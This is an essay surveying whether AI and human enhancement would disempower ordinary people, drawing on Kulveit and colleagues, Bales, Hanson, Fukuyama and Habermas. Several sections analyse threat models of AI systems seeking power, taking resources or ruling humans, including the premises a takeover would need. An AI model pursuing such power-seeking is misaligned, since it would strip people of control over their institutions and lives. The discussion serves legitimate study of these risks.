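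Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the main owners and that their property claims will hold at any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law for protection against superintelligent machines to writing an ownership claim in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that if people did keep control, a very small tax could support everyone comfortably. But people with neither capital nor useful labour would have no leverage, so he regards whatever they received as charity.

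### Votes when the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that relies on ordinary people as soldiers and police can't mistreat their families too badly, because the troops may refuse orders or let the government fall. Governments also need officials, who apply the rules with some judgement of their own. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

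AI could end a government's dependence on its people. The government could tax the profits of AI companies, keep order with drones and run its offices with software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators still need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but that a dictator with a loyal automated army and police force would not.

Oil states offer a partial preview of life under a government that needs little tax from its citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government can use the money to keep the army and leading families loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia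 and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state provides citizens with free health care and many public jobs. Those citizens cannot vote their rulers out, but their disempowerment is closer to relative than to absolute.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it remains one. It also kept taxing its citizens and put much of the oil money into a national fund. The general pattern is disputed too. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. An established democracy can apparently survive a government that doesn't need much tax from its citizens. But oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, civil servants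 or workers, as AI might, so AI would be a harder test.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Automation does not itself abolish elections, and pensioners show that votes can protect people who no longer work. Few pensioners could serve as soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on pensions and politicians are wary of cutting them. But pensioners live in states that depend on workers, most of whom have parents drawing a pension and expect one themselves. No country has tested whether votes would be enough if the government needed hardly anyone to work or fight.

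Votes could also lose their effect even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Voters might get much of what they asked for, but if they didn't, they would struggle to find out why. A government that ignored them would have less to fear from a strike or a refusal to pay taxes.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem by shifting the burden onto the state. Workers can withhold their labour and taxes, but people who live on state payments have neither to withhold. If the government stopped serving its citizens, it would have power over them because it could threaten to end their payments.

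Alaska has tested this on a small scale, paying its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money, which reduced each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaskans had votes, courts and jobs, so most could absorb the loss, but people with no other income would have been in serious trouble.

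Duvenaud expects a basic income to make politics nastier as well. If the total is fixed, more for one group means less for another, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Millions of people with no jobs would have time to protest, and he thinks governments would respond by restricting their freedom. He concedes that people could instead campaign together for a larger total. That seems at least as likely to be worth their effort, since even a slightly higher tax on a vast AI economy could raise more than any group could take from another.

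### If enhanced people run the state

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about machines. If enhanced people worked as soldiers, tax officials and judges, the state would still depend on human beings. An enhanced police officer might refuse to fire on a crowd because her unenhanced brother was in it. So enhancement could preserve a check on government that automation would remove, but only as long as enhanced people could compete with machines for those jobs.

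A government that depended on enhanced people would have to bargain with them, but it needn't offer everyone else the same terms. Prussia similarly favoured its biggest taxpayers from 1849 to 1918. It sorted voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class chose the same number of electors. In 1849 fewer than 5% of voters were in the top class and more than 80% were in the bottom one, so a rich man's vote counted many times as much as a labourer's. If enhanced people paid nearly all the tax, some of them might find such a system fair.

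Unenhanced people might eventually be a minority of voters. A minority of 20% can still decide elections if the other 80% are evenly split, as enhanced people might well be, since they would disagree about taxes and schools as everyone does. The minority has much less influence if the majority votes as a bloc. If every copy of an upload had a vote, ten uploads that doubled their numbers ten times would outvote a town of 10,000 people. In his comparison with immigration, Hanson himself warns that newcomers might vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper. To prevent this, a democracy would have to limit copying or deny some copies the vote, and denying votes would abandon the equal treatment that his argument relies on.

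### Equal rights and who counts as competent

Owning property and voting depend on the law treating someone as a full person who can manage her own affairs. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people would have no claim to a higher moral status, the standing that makes a being matter for its own sake and limits what others may do to it. On his threshold view, everyone who has certain capacities at a minimum level, such as the ability to act on reasons and answer for what they do, has the same status, and having more of these capacities doesn't raise it. Similarly, a driving licence gives a racing driver the same right to use the road as someone who barely passed the test.

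An enhanced majority can also raise the level of ability a person needs to count as competent. Daniel Wikler raised a worry of this kind in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Today, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't handle money or understand a contract. Most adults count as competent partly because they can cope with the everyday tasks of their society. An enhanced majority might prefer a more complicated society, with contracts, taxes and medical choices that suit its own abilities. A person of ordinary intelligence would then fail at everyday tasks without having changed, and the majority could take over her decisions in the sincere belief that this was for her own good.

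Unenhanced people could meet Buchanan's threshold for equal moral status and still lose legal powers, because people with equal moral status can have different legal powers. Most people think a ten-year-old's life matters as much as an adult's, but the child can't take out a mortgage. An adult placed under guardianship can lose control of her property and, in many places, the right to vote. A single court ruling could therefore take both from an unenhanced person, even if everyone involved agreed that her life mattered as much as theirs.

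The majority could avoid this by keeping contracts simple, at some disadvantage to itself, or by giving her an AI assistant to explain them. The United Nations disability convention of 2006 already calls for governments to help disabled people exercise their legal capacity. An assistant would help her with many ordinary decisions, but she might be unable to judge its explanations of harder ones. She would then be in the same position as the nephew approving a merger he doesn't understand.

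Other philosophers doubt that the threshold for persons is the highest one. Nicholas Agar argued in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013) that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. Stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more, so he thinks it would be surprising if nothing could rank above persons. We may be no better at imagining what would earn the higher status than a mouse is at understanding why persons matter more than mice. Thomas Douglas, in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), also argued that Buchanan had not ruled out such beings.

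Agar and Douglas disagree mainly about what would follow if some beings had higher moral status than ordinary people. Agar fears that such beings might be morally entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for large enough benefits, much as people now sacrifice animals in medical research. He concludes that creating them would be wrong. Douglas replies that the benefits might compensate ordinary people for this risk, or outweigh it. For example, if such beings cured most diseases, an ordinary person might be safer overall, even with weaker protection against being sacrificed.

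Agar's argument that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible is fairly weak. It extrapolates from only three levels of status, and each step up brought a capacity that people can describe, first feeling and then reasoning. Nobody has described the capacity that would bring the next step. If nobody could describe it even in principle, it is hard to see what would count as evidence for or against it.

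The woman's legal rights depend more on what her neighbours believe than on who is right. An enhanced majority could wrongly believe it had a higher status and legislate accordingly. Francis Fukuyama, who bases equal rights on a shared human nature, would expect such beliefs to spread if enhancement changed that nature. A threshold also has a more practical basis. Assadi points out that animals don't take part in a system in which each side leaves the other's life and property alone. Unenhanced people can make and keep agreements, however clever the other party is. That gives others a reason to include them in the law, though a weaker one if they have little to offer and can do little harm.

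### Why some powerless groups kept what they had

Retired people show that a group can stop producing and keep its wealth, votes and rights. Monarchs are a less comforting example, because the surviving ones have kept wealth and standing without control. The British king keeps his palaces and fortune partly because his predecessors gave up nearly all their power. Louis XVI and Nicholas II tried to hold on to much more of theirs, and both were deposed and later killed.

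Small states also keep some control. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and the same single vote in the United Nations General Assembly as China. Much of its income comes from fishing licences and the rights to the internet ending ".tv", so it depends largely on others respecting its claims. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Kuwait's oil was certainly one reason, but many governments also had an interest in showing that a large country could not simply absorb a small one. This is an example of Assadi's mechanism, in which powerful outsiders defend a rule that they want for themselves.

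Assadi's own examples are more ambiguous. He argues that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the conquerors kept these families because ruling through them was easier, and the royal house of Hyderabad lost its position in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also describes how the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to spare the people for the taxes they could pay. These cases support Kulveit and colleagues' claim about usefulness at least as well as they support Assadi's claim about property.

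The Cherokee had much of what Hanson recommends. They had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and adopted a form of government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and in the 1830s the federal government forced them west, despite an 1832 Supreme Court ruling in their favour. Assadi considers the removal irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight. He may be right about the country as a whole, but the settlers got the land at once, other people suffered most of the later consequences, and the settlers could vote in American elections, unlike the Cherokee. Even Thomas Jefferson's gentler policy, which Assadi prefers and calls economically rational though not necessarily just, would have taken perhaps 90% of the tribes' land through partly forced sales.

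Aboriginal Tasmanians lost more. In the early nineteenth century, British colonists killed many of them, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to an island, where many died. Assadi explains the outcome by the enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last explanation is doubtful, because a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the survivors in the early 1830s and persuaded many of them to leave, though the colonists had little reason to keep their side of a bargain.

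The groups that kept their property mostly held it under rules that someone powerful also needed, or were useful to whoever could have taken it. The Cherokee and the Tasmanians had land that settlers wanted, and the settlers had little fear that the same would be done to them. Weakness alone does not explain the difference, since pensioners and Tuvaluans could not defend themselves by force either.

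On these grounds, unenhanced people would start in a strong position. They already share a legal system, and often a family, with the people who may outcompete them. Assadi likewise thinks expropriation is much less likely if AI systems join human institutions gradually than if a separate and very powerful AI society suddenly confronts people. He puts the risk of extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AI systems get property rights in time, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These estimates are guesses, and they leave out the kind of loss the Cherokee suffered. Unenhanced people's position would weaken over time. After several generations, most enhanced people might have no unenhanced relatives, and land and energy might be scarce enough to be worth taking.

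## When displacement counts as human disempowerment

Suppose an unenhanced woman keeps her house and pension, but enhanced people and AI systems make every decision outside her household. Whether humanity has lost power depends on who counts as human and what counts as losing power.

### Who counts as human

On the simplest, biological definition, humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. Genetically edited children are therefore as human as anyone else, while an upload is not human because it has no living body. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction this way, as the disappearance of every living member of the species. They treat the end of humanity's future as a separate matter, since descendants or other successors might carry civilisation on, and they ask anyone who counts successors to define continuity. A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) suggests that uploads could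 bring biological people back whenever they liked by assembling a human genome and making artificial sperm and egg cells. The species' survival would then depend on what the uploads wanted.

A more personal definition covers the people now alive and whatever they choose to become. Under this definition, a man who uploads himself has not been displaced if he survives the procedure, though philosophers dispute whether he would. But the definition leaves out everyone not yet born, so taken strictly it implies that humanity will be gone in about 120 years even if nothing unusual happens. Including the children people choose to have avoids this result, but it is then unclear whether to count an AI that its builder sincerely regards as a child.

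"Humanity" could also mean us and all our descendants. A posthuman born a thousand years from now would then be part of humanity, however strange it was. So would Bostrom's society of efficient minds in which nobody is conscious, if it grew out of uploaded people, though most of us would hesitate to say that humanity was flourishing there.

The remaining definition covers whoever carries on human values. It might include an AI that cared about friendship and fairness and exclude a cruel great-grandson. But people alive today disagree about values, so anyone applying this definition must first decide which ones matter. It also gives an odd result when applied to the past, since many of our ancestors would have found our views on religion and marriage appalling.

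Enhanced people are human by biology and descent, and most would probably share many of our values. The definition of "human" therefore matters much more if uploads or AI systems take the lead.

### What counts as losing power

Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity can no longer direct the economy's resources toward its chosen ends.

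Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals, and add that the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. People who want the sun to rise get what they want, for example, but they don't control the sunrise. Similarly, if a person living under AI rule gets good food and a warm house whatever she does, she has what she wants without controlling it. She may still control smaller things, such as which friends she sees or what she plants in her garden.

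Sienicki and Sienicki set the strictest test, requiring that people have no realistic way to regain control. People could meet this test while prosperous and still holding formal authority that no longer affects anything. But permanence is hard to establish, because a failure to regain control by a certain date doesn't prove that it's impossible. For example, a council that has deferred to software for thirty years might still take its powers back.

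A wider definition includes cases where values that people endorse lose their influence, even though people still hold every office. Factory farming is a plausible example. Many people who buy cheap meat dislike how the animals live, but their dislike has little effect on how farms operate. This definition covers competition that humans run but hardly anyone wants, which the other definitions can miss. Its weakness is that values also lose influence when people change their minds. Members of a church may stop believing, for example, without any outside force causing it.

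The tests differ in how they judge the woman's town council, whose staff are all software and whose members approve budgets they only partly understand. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this is relative disempowerment if people's share of influence has fallen. By Chin and colleagues' standard, the council is still in control if it can decide to build a library and reliably get one. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, it has lost nothing permanently as long as it could hire people again and run the town with them.

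Enhancement makes that last test harder to apply. Suppose anyone in town can buy an enhancement that would let them follow the budget debate. The woman could then realistically regain influence, but only by becoming enhanced. Every unenhanced person could escape powerlessness this way, even if those who stay unenhanced never regain influence. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on whether she cares about staying unenhanced or only about having a say.

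### Why more power for AI need not mean less for people

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) shows that the argument that people must lose power if AI gains it relies on two different meanings of "power". One is power over someone, the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. The other is power to do things, the capacity for a broad range of actions. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But both can gain power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with it, while her patients gain health and can do more too.

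The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek the power to do things, but it doesn't follow that anyone else loses.

Bales distinguishes three ways people might lose. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over them. Some power over people is legitimate, and he borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their good. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

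The argument from powerful AI to any of these outcomes needs further premises. Some systems would need to have goals that reward gathering power and that people cannot steer toward human welfare. An AI asked for advice on one share trade in the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might take everything it could. These systems would also have to outnumber people and be much more capable than them at the relevant tasks, and people would have to give them a good deal of power voluntarily.

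The remaining premises concern the situation in which AI systems and people meet. A system has a reason to rule people only if it can use their labour or has something to fear from them. If it is too weak, it can't rule them, and if it is strong enough, it may not need to. Bales calls the range between these extremes a Goldilocks zone, and he isn't sure it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade, and between countries it often doesn't, because wars are expensive even for the winner. A system that wanted only resources wouldn't have to be in the Goldilocks zone, since it could take people's land without giving them orders. This argument depends instead on the premise that gathering resources leaves less for others.

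Bales doesn't think these premises are all necessary for a radical loss of human power, or that together they would guarantee it. In 2024 he judged the existing arguments for them speculative. The premises about ability have become easier to accept since then, because AI agents now plan gene-editing experiments and write most of the code at a leading AI company. Greater ability is much weaker evidence for the premises about goals, or for the claim that force works better than trade.

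His paper is about AI systems that actively seize power. Displacement through competition needs no seizure, but the gap in the argument remains. If the woman's enhanced neighbours double their income by inventing something useful, she may be better off too. She loses when what they gain is scarce, such as land or a say in shared decisions. The town has one budget, so the more influence they have over it, the less she has. She therefore always loses something when she is displaced from collective decisions, though displacement from production can leave her unharmed.

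### Five cases

| Case | Has humanity lost power? | Have individual people lost power? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone enhances by choice | No. The same people and their children are in charge, with greater abilities. | No, unless some fall behind for good when better enhancements arrive. |
| An enhanced minority rules | No. The rulers are members of the species. | Yes, most people have. The loss is permanent if they can neither join the minority nor remove it. |
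| Uploads of a few people dominate | Yes, if humanity means the biological species. No, if descent or shared values are enough. | Yes, nearly everyone. Even the originals have lost it if their uploads are only copies. |
| AI rules and humans live well | Yes, unless the AI itself counts as human. The loss is permanent only if people can't take control back. | Yes in public affairs, but not in their private lives. |
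| People enhance only because they would otherwise be destitute | Not to machines, since people still hold the leading place. But they may be unable to stop a competition they dislike. | Partly. They gain abilities and lose the option of refusing. |

When everyone enhances by choice, displacement is complete and nobody is worse off for it. Unenhanced people disappear the way illiterate people disappear from a country where everyone learns to read. Displacement therefore counts as disempowerment only when some additional fact about power also holds.

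On Bales's definition, even a single human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. By that standard, humanity was as much in charge under the pharaohs as it is in any democracy. It would also remain in charge if ten enhanced people decided everything for eight billion others, though those others would have no reason to find this reassuring.

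Requiring each person to keep control is too strict, though. One voter among fifty million almost never changes the result of an election, so nearly everyone alive would already count as disempowered. Chin and colleagues also consider control by groups, such as companies and governments, which is more useful here. If unenhanced people could still bring down a government by voting together, or win a change in the law by organising, they would have power even though none of them had it individually. Pensioners have this kind of power today. People arguing over whether "humans" would remain in control easily forget the groups between the individual and humanity as a whole, but most people get whatever public influence they have through such groups.

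The definition of "human" matters most for uploads. If uploads count as human, then humans would run all of Hanson's upload economy, but nearly everyone alive would have no copy in it. Counting uploads as human would not return any power to the people who lost it, and it may make little difference to them whether the beings who outbid them for land count as human.

People who agree about nearly everything else disagree about whether displacement by AI counts as disempowerment. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because human weapons would do them too much damage if they tried to take it. Humans would govern themselves and could live well. Bales thinks they would still be largely disenfranchised, though he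 admits that some would not call this disempowerment. He leaves the question partly open because he suspects that whether the word fits depends on how bad the outcome is.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. People control no other star system today, so they would lose nothing compared with the present, but almost everything compared with a future in which they might have settled the galaxy themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' talk of lost potential fits the second comparison. The woman probably never expected a say over other star systems, so the first comparison seems more natural for her. If AI systems ran her town as well, she would have lost something on either comparison, because people used to run it.

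### Whether enhancing under pressure is a choice

Imagine a hundred unenhanced accountants. One wants an implant whatever the others do. The other 99 would prefer that nobody had one, but one of them will get an implant if a single colleague has one, another if two colleagues do, and so on up to 99. Once the enthusiast gets hers, the others follow one by one, and soon all hundred have implants, although a vote beforehand would have gone 99 to 1 against. Sparrow's enhanced rat race has the same structure, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar among firms and governments, where those who resist competitive pressure are eventually replaced by those who don't.

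Every accountant signed a consent form for the implant, and nobody threatened anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the choice voluntary. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that other people can narrow your options without making your choice involuntary, as long as they act within their rights. In his example, people pair off in marriage until only two are left, who can marry each other or stay single. Both may have preferred someone else, but Nozick says their choice is still voluntary because everyone before them was entitled to choose as they did. By the same reasoning, each accountant was entitled to get an implant, so the last one to give in did so voluntarily, even if he would otherwise have been destitute.

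Serena Olsaretti rejected this view in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998). On her account, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. She describes a woman who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays only because she would die in the desert. Because voluntariness depends on the person's reason, an accountant who always wanted an implant gets it voluntarily, even if refusing would have ruined her, but a colleague who gets one only because refusing would have ruined him does not.

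Olsaretti's account is more useful than Nozick's for deciding whether someone has lost power. Nozick's addresses whether anyone wronged the accountant, and perhaps nobody did, but he still can't refuse the implant and keep a decent life. Olsaretti's account also suggests a practical test. A government could guarantee a decent income to anyone who stays unenhanced and see how many people still choose to enhance. If nearly all did, pressure was probably not the main reason for enhancing.

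Pressure to acquire an ability doesn't by itself disempower anyone. Hardly anyone in a rich country can earn a good living without learning to read, and few people regard literacy as a loss of power. But many imaginable implants differ from literacy in what happens after someone acquires them. A reader keeps the skill for life, no manufacturer can switch it off, and she can use it to campaign against compulsory schooling. An accountant whose implant needs its maker's software may find that he is even less able to object than before. If the implant were as secure as literacy and helped him understand the rules of his profession, he might end up with more power, despite having had no real choice.

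The hundred accountants don't clearly fit any of Bales's three categories. Nobody dominated them, because nobody was in charge of the competition. They weren't incapacitated either, since they still had work and could do it better than before. Chin and colleagues' definition describes their problem best. As a group, the accountants had an attainable goal, to keep the profession as it was, but no means of achieving it. A professional body with the authority to restrict implants could have provided one. If the whole world behaved like these accountants, every individual might be more capable than anyone alive today while humanity as a whole was unable to choose its future.

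### Whether children have always displaced their parents

Robin Hanson argues that powerful heirs with different values are nothing new. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned about machines that would surpass people and might destroy what people value. In his reply, reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of "machines", and it still made sense. He pointed out that humanity's abilities have grown faster and faster, and that values have changed faster whenever abilities did. People live at least as long as they used to, so each lifetime now contains more change, and older people share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. He thinks it hardly matters whether those younger people are flesh or machines.

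He went further in his 2023 post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, arguing that our descendants would abandon our values even if nobody built AI. He reasons that culture is very flexible, and he expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. By this argument, it is inconsistent to call it disempowerment when posthumans or AI systems take over from us but not when children take over from their parents.

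Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AI systems are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says that most of this has been culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, AI developers are passing on human habits such as laughter, friendship, trade and law, and AI systems will pass them on to their own successors.

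Hanson defends this use of "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, which defines a descendant as roughly any later thing that resembles you because of you. By this definition, a novel is its author's descendant, and even a pebble that moves because you kicked another pebble into it technically counts as a descendant. Hanson accepts these cases but says such descendants are not very valuable. A definition this broad can't settle how anyone should treat AI. A reply published beneath his 2012 comment points out that we could call a computer virus our child without treating it like one. The argument works only if AI resembles children in the ways that matter.

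By Hanson's own criteria, the descendants who most deserve support are those who inherit many of our features, need our help, do little harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. AI may do well on inheritance and spread. But ordinary children are also our descendants, and an AI that lowered their wages and raised the price they pay for land would do badly on harm.

He argues against this rivalry by comparing AI to space travel. He thinks it would be silly to forbid people to leave the Earth for fear that their descendants in space might one day dominate those who stayed. Until someone lives in space, nobody belongs to either side. He concedes that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. This is a large concession, because it covers anyone who plans to have ordinary children and expects AI to outcompete them.

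#### Similarity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed Hanson's argument in his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He finds parts of it implausible but thinks Hanson has noticed a real discomfort about trying to control the values of those who come after us. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will be similar to us. Developers may train AI systems to fit into a human economy, but a system can do a job well without sharing its colleagues' values. Human children inherit bodies that feel hunger, pain and affection much as their parents' do, which probably limits how much their values can differ from their parents'.

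But similarity doesn't always favour biological heirs. A fresh upload of the woman would be more like her than her grandchildren are, at least until it began to change itself. Edited children would be nearly as similar to their parents as other children are. This reply is therefore strongest when the successors are AI systems or distant posthumans.

Hanson also points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost any being is glad its makers did not give it different values, even one that wants as much suffering as possible. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would have approved of our values after thinking it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but someone might have persuaded him that it was wrong. If so, the people who abolished it carried on something he cared about.

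Hanson can't easily accept this, because he thinks that competition and chance have changed values much more than reasoning has. But if he is right, the comparison with earlier generations is no longer reassuring, because people throughout history have repeatedly lost their influence to heirs they would have rejected even on reflection. We might have to count that as a kind of disempowerment too, at least if "humanity" means whoever carries on human values.

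#### Upbringing

Children are born helpless and depend on adults for nearly twenty years. Hanson notes that parents have long tried to pass on their values during this time, "with modest success". By the time children can overrule their parents, most of them are attached to their parents and used to living by shared rules. An AI system may never be both fully formed and weak.

Developers shape AI systems during training, and they can test and correct them far more thoroughly than any parent could correct a child. But a few companies do this work, and they answer to customers and investors. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about a generation that learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased. He thought the power would belong to a small group within that generation, and that everyone born later would be subject to it. On that view, successful shaping of AI would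 leave a few people in control of the future, and humanity would have kept its power only in the sense that some humans still held it.

Hanson compares thorough control over descendants' values to totalitarianism. Carlsmith replies that choosing which being to create is different from brainwashing one that already exists. He adds that this defence only partly applies to present AI, because training doesn't create a mind from scratch, which makes the worry about brainwashing more serious.

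#### Consent

Parents usually choose to have children and know that the children will outlive them, whereas most people have made no such choice about AI. This difference is real but smaller than it appears, because adults without children never agreed to let other people's children run the world, and no generation has voted on whether to have a successor. People tolerate this largely because they keep their own rights and property while they are alive. In many rich countries, people over sixty hold a large share of the wealth and vote more reliably than the young. Power passes to the next generation mostly through retirement and death. Agreeing to a successor therefore seems to matter less than keeping one's own place in society for life.

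#### Speed

That ability depends on how fast things change. If change sped up fiftyfold, as Hanson expects, a 40-year-old woman with 40 years left would live through as much change as now takes 2,000 years, or 80 generations of 25 years each. Her great-grandparents had mostly died by the time their ideas went out of fashion, but she would be alive throughout these changes, and others would have decades in which they could use their power against her.

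Hanson's comparison therefore works best for enhanced children who grow up in ordinary families and take over at the ordinary pace. Their parents would lose little more than parents always have. The comparison works much less well for AI systems or uploads that arrive as adults and overtake living people within a few years. Hanson partly accepts this, since he thinks a peaceful retirement for older minds is "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

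## Arguments for preserving the present human form

Someone who is happy for children to replace their parents may still object to successors who are no longer human in the present sense. Philosophers and political thinkers have given several reasons for keeping people roughly as they are, and these reasons could support different goals. The woman in the imagined town may want people like her to go on existing, to live well, to remain the majority, or to govern the town. A reason to keep a few unenhanced people alive and comfortable may not justify leaving them in charge.

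### Fukuyama on equal rights

Thomas Jefferson wrote that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) fears that genetic enhancement could create such a division. He argues that the belief in equality rests partly on observation. In 1776 white men with property thought that women and black people lacked the intelligence or character for politics, and societies extended rights to both groups as people came to see that this was false. If rich parents bought better genes for their children, a claim of inborn superiority might become true.

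His essay *Transhumanism* (2004) bases equal rights on a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, breaks the argument into steps:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only beings with this essence have inherent value and deserve equal rights.
3. Enhancement would take the essence away.
4. So enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights.

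Bostrom objects mainly to the claim about who has value. If a visitor from outer space were conscious and could act morally, she would matter even without the human essence. Fukuyama could widen the essence to mean the capacity for moral agency, which would include the visitor, but then enhancement would not take it away. Someone with a better memory and a longer life can still tell right from wrong. According to The Christian Century's review of his book, Fukuyama calls the essence Factor X and includes in it reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Most enhancements people discuss would leave all of these in place.

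The argument therefore fails as a theory of who deserves rights, but it works better as a prediction of what people will believe. In Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama says that poor people in the Middle Ages were shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats because they ate badly. He thinks these visible differences strengthened the belief that society needed separate political classes. Peasants had fewer rights even though the aristocrats were wrong to infer that they deserved fewer.

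*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) relies on institutions to protect unenhanced people from enhanced ones. Modern societies already include people of very different abilities, and their laws protect the weak as well as the strong. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up and enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. Bostrom also argues that giving one group moral recognition doesn't require taking it from another, since men kept their status when women gained theirs. Like Kornienko, he expects no clear line between enhanced and unenhanced people. These arguments are fairly reassuring about modest enhancements, but height is an easy case because short people can do nearly every job that tall people can and can understand the budget without their help.

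Fukuyama's view of rights might not protect unenhanced people. When Walker asked him about Neanderthals, he answered that people should protect them from suffering but could reasonably deny them the vote if they never developed mentally beyond the level of a seven-year-old. Posthumans could use the same reasoning to deny unenhanced people the vote. The threshold view of moral status is a safer basis for their rights, because it holds that ability above the threshold brings no extra standing.

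Fukuyama also argues for caution because he thinks our good and bad traits are so closely connected that nobody can change one without disturbing others. In his view, people who never felt jealousy, for example, would never feel love. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, cites Allen Buchanan's answer that there is nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of human nature if the good parts are safe. Fukuyama doubts that anyone could know they were safe. He may well be right about a new edit that affects temperament, at least until the first children grow up. But his doubt is a reason to go slowly and test carefully, and it hardly applies to an edit that only prevents a disease.

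### Habermas on being made by someone else

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) bases his case against genetic enhancement on a difference between choosing a child's genes and shaping her upbringing. Suppose a couple choose genes for musical talent because they want a violinist, and their daughter grows up to hate the violin. If they had only pushed her into lessons, she could argue with them about it at fifteen or at thirty and reject their reasons, but she can't argue with a gene.

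Habermas argues that to be the author of her own life, a person must be able to regard her aims as her own. He thinks this requires a starting point that no other person controlled, which birth has always provided. He borrows from Hannah Arendt the idea that every birth begins something new, which lets people see themselves as able to make new beginnings too. Upbringing also shapes a child, but it works through reasons that she can later dispute. If parents design her genes to suit their own preferences, they put an intention into her body before she can respond. She may come to see her body as something manufactured, and she can never be on equal terms with the people who designed it. Habermas concludes that genetic intervention should be limited to therapy, where a doctor may presume the future patient's consent because almost anyone would agree to avoid a serious illness. Nobody can presume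 a child's consent to a goal such as making her a violinist.

Habermas claims only that some children will reject the plan their parents had in designing their genes, and that no one can rule out such cases in advance. He even asks why people shouldn't get used to the idea of being designed and say "so what?" He doesn't assume that genes fix what a person becomes, since knowing about the design might be enough to trouble a child, whatever the genes do.

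The natural reply is that nobody chooses her own genes. Bostrom argues that a daughter whose parents selected her genes has as much choice in life as one whose genes came about by chance, and may even have more, since health, intelligence and self-control open up more ways of living than they close. He recalls that predictions in the 1970s of severe psychological damage to children conceived by IVF proved entirely false. He adds that if playing Mozart during pregnancy made children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might discover her parents had "programmed" her. Much of upbringing is equally impossible to undo. An adult can reject her parents' religion, but she can't change her first language or what she ate as a baby.

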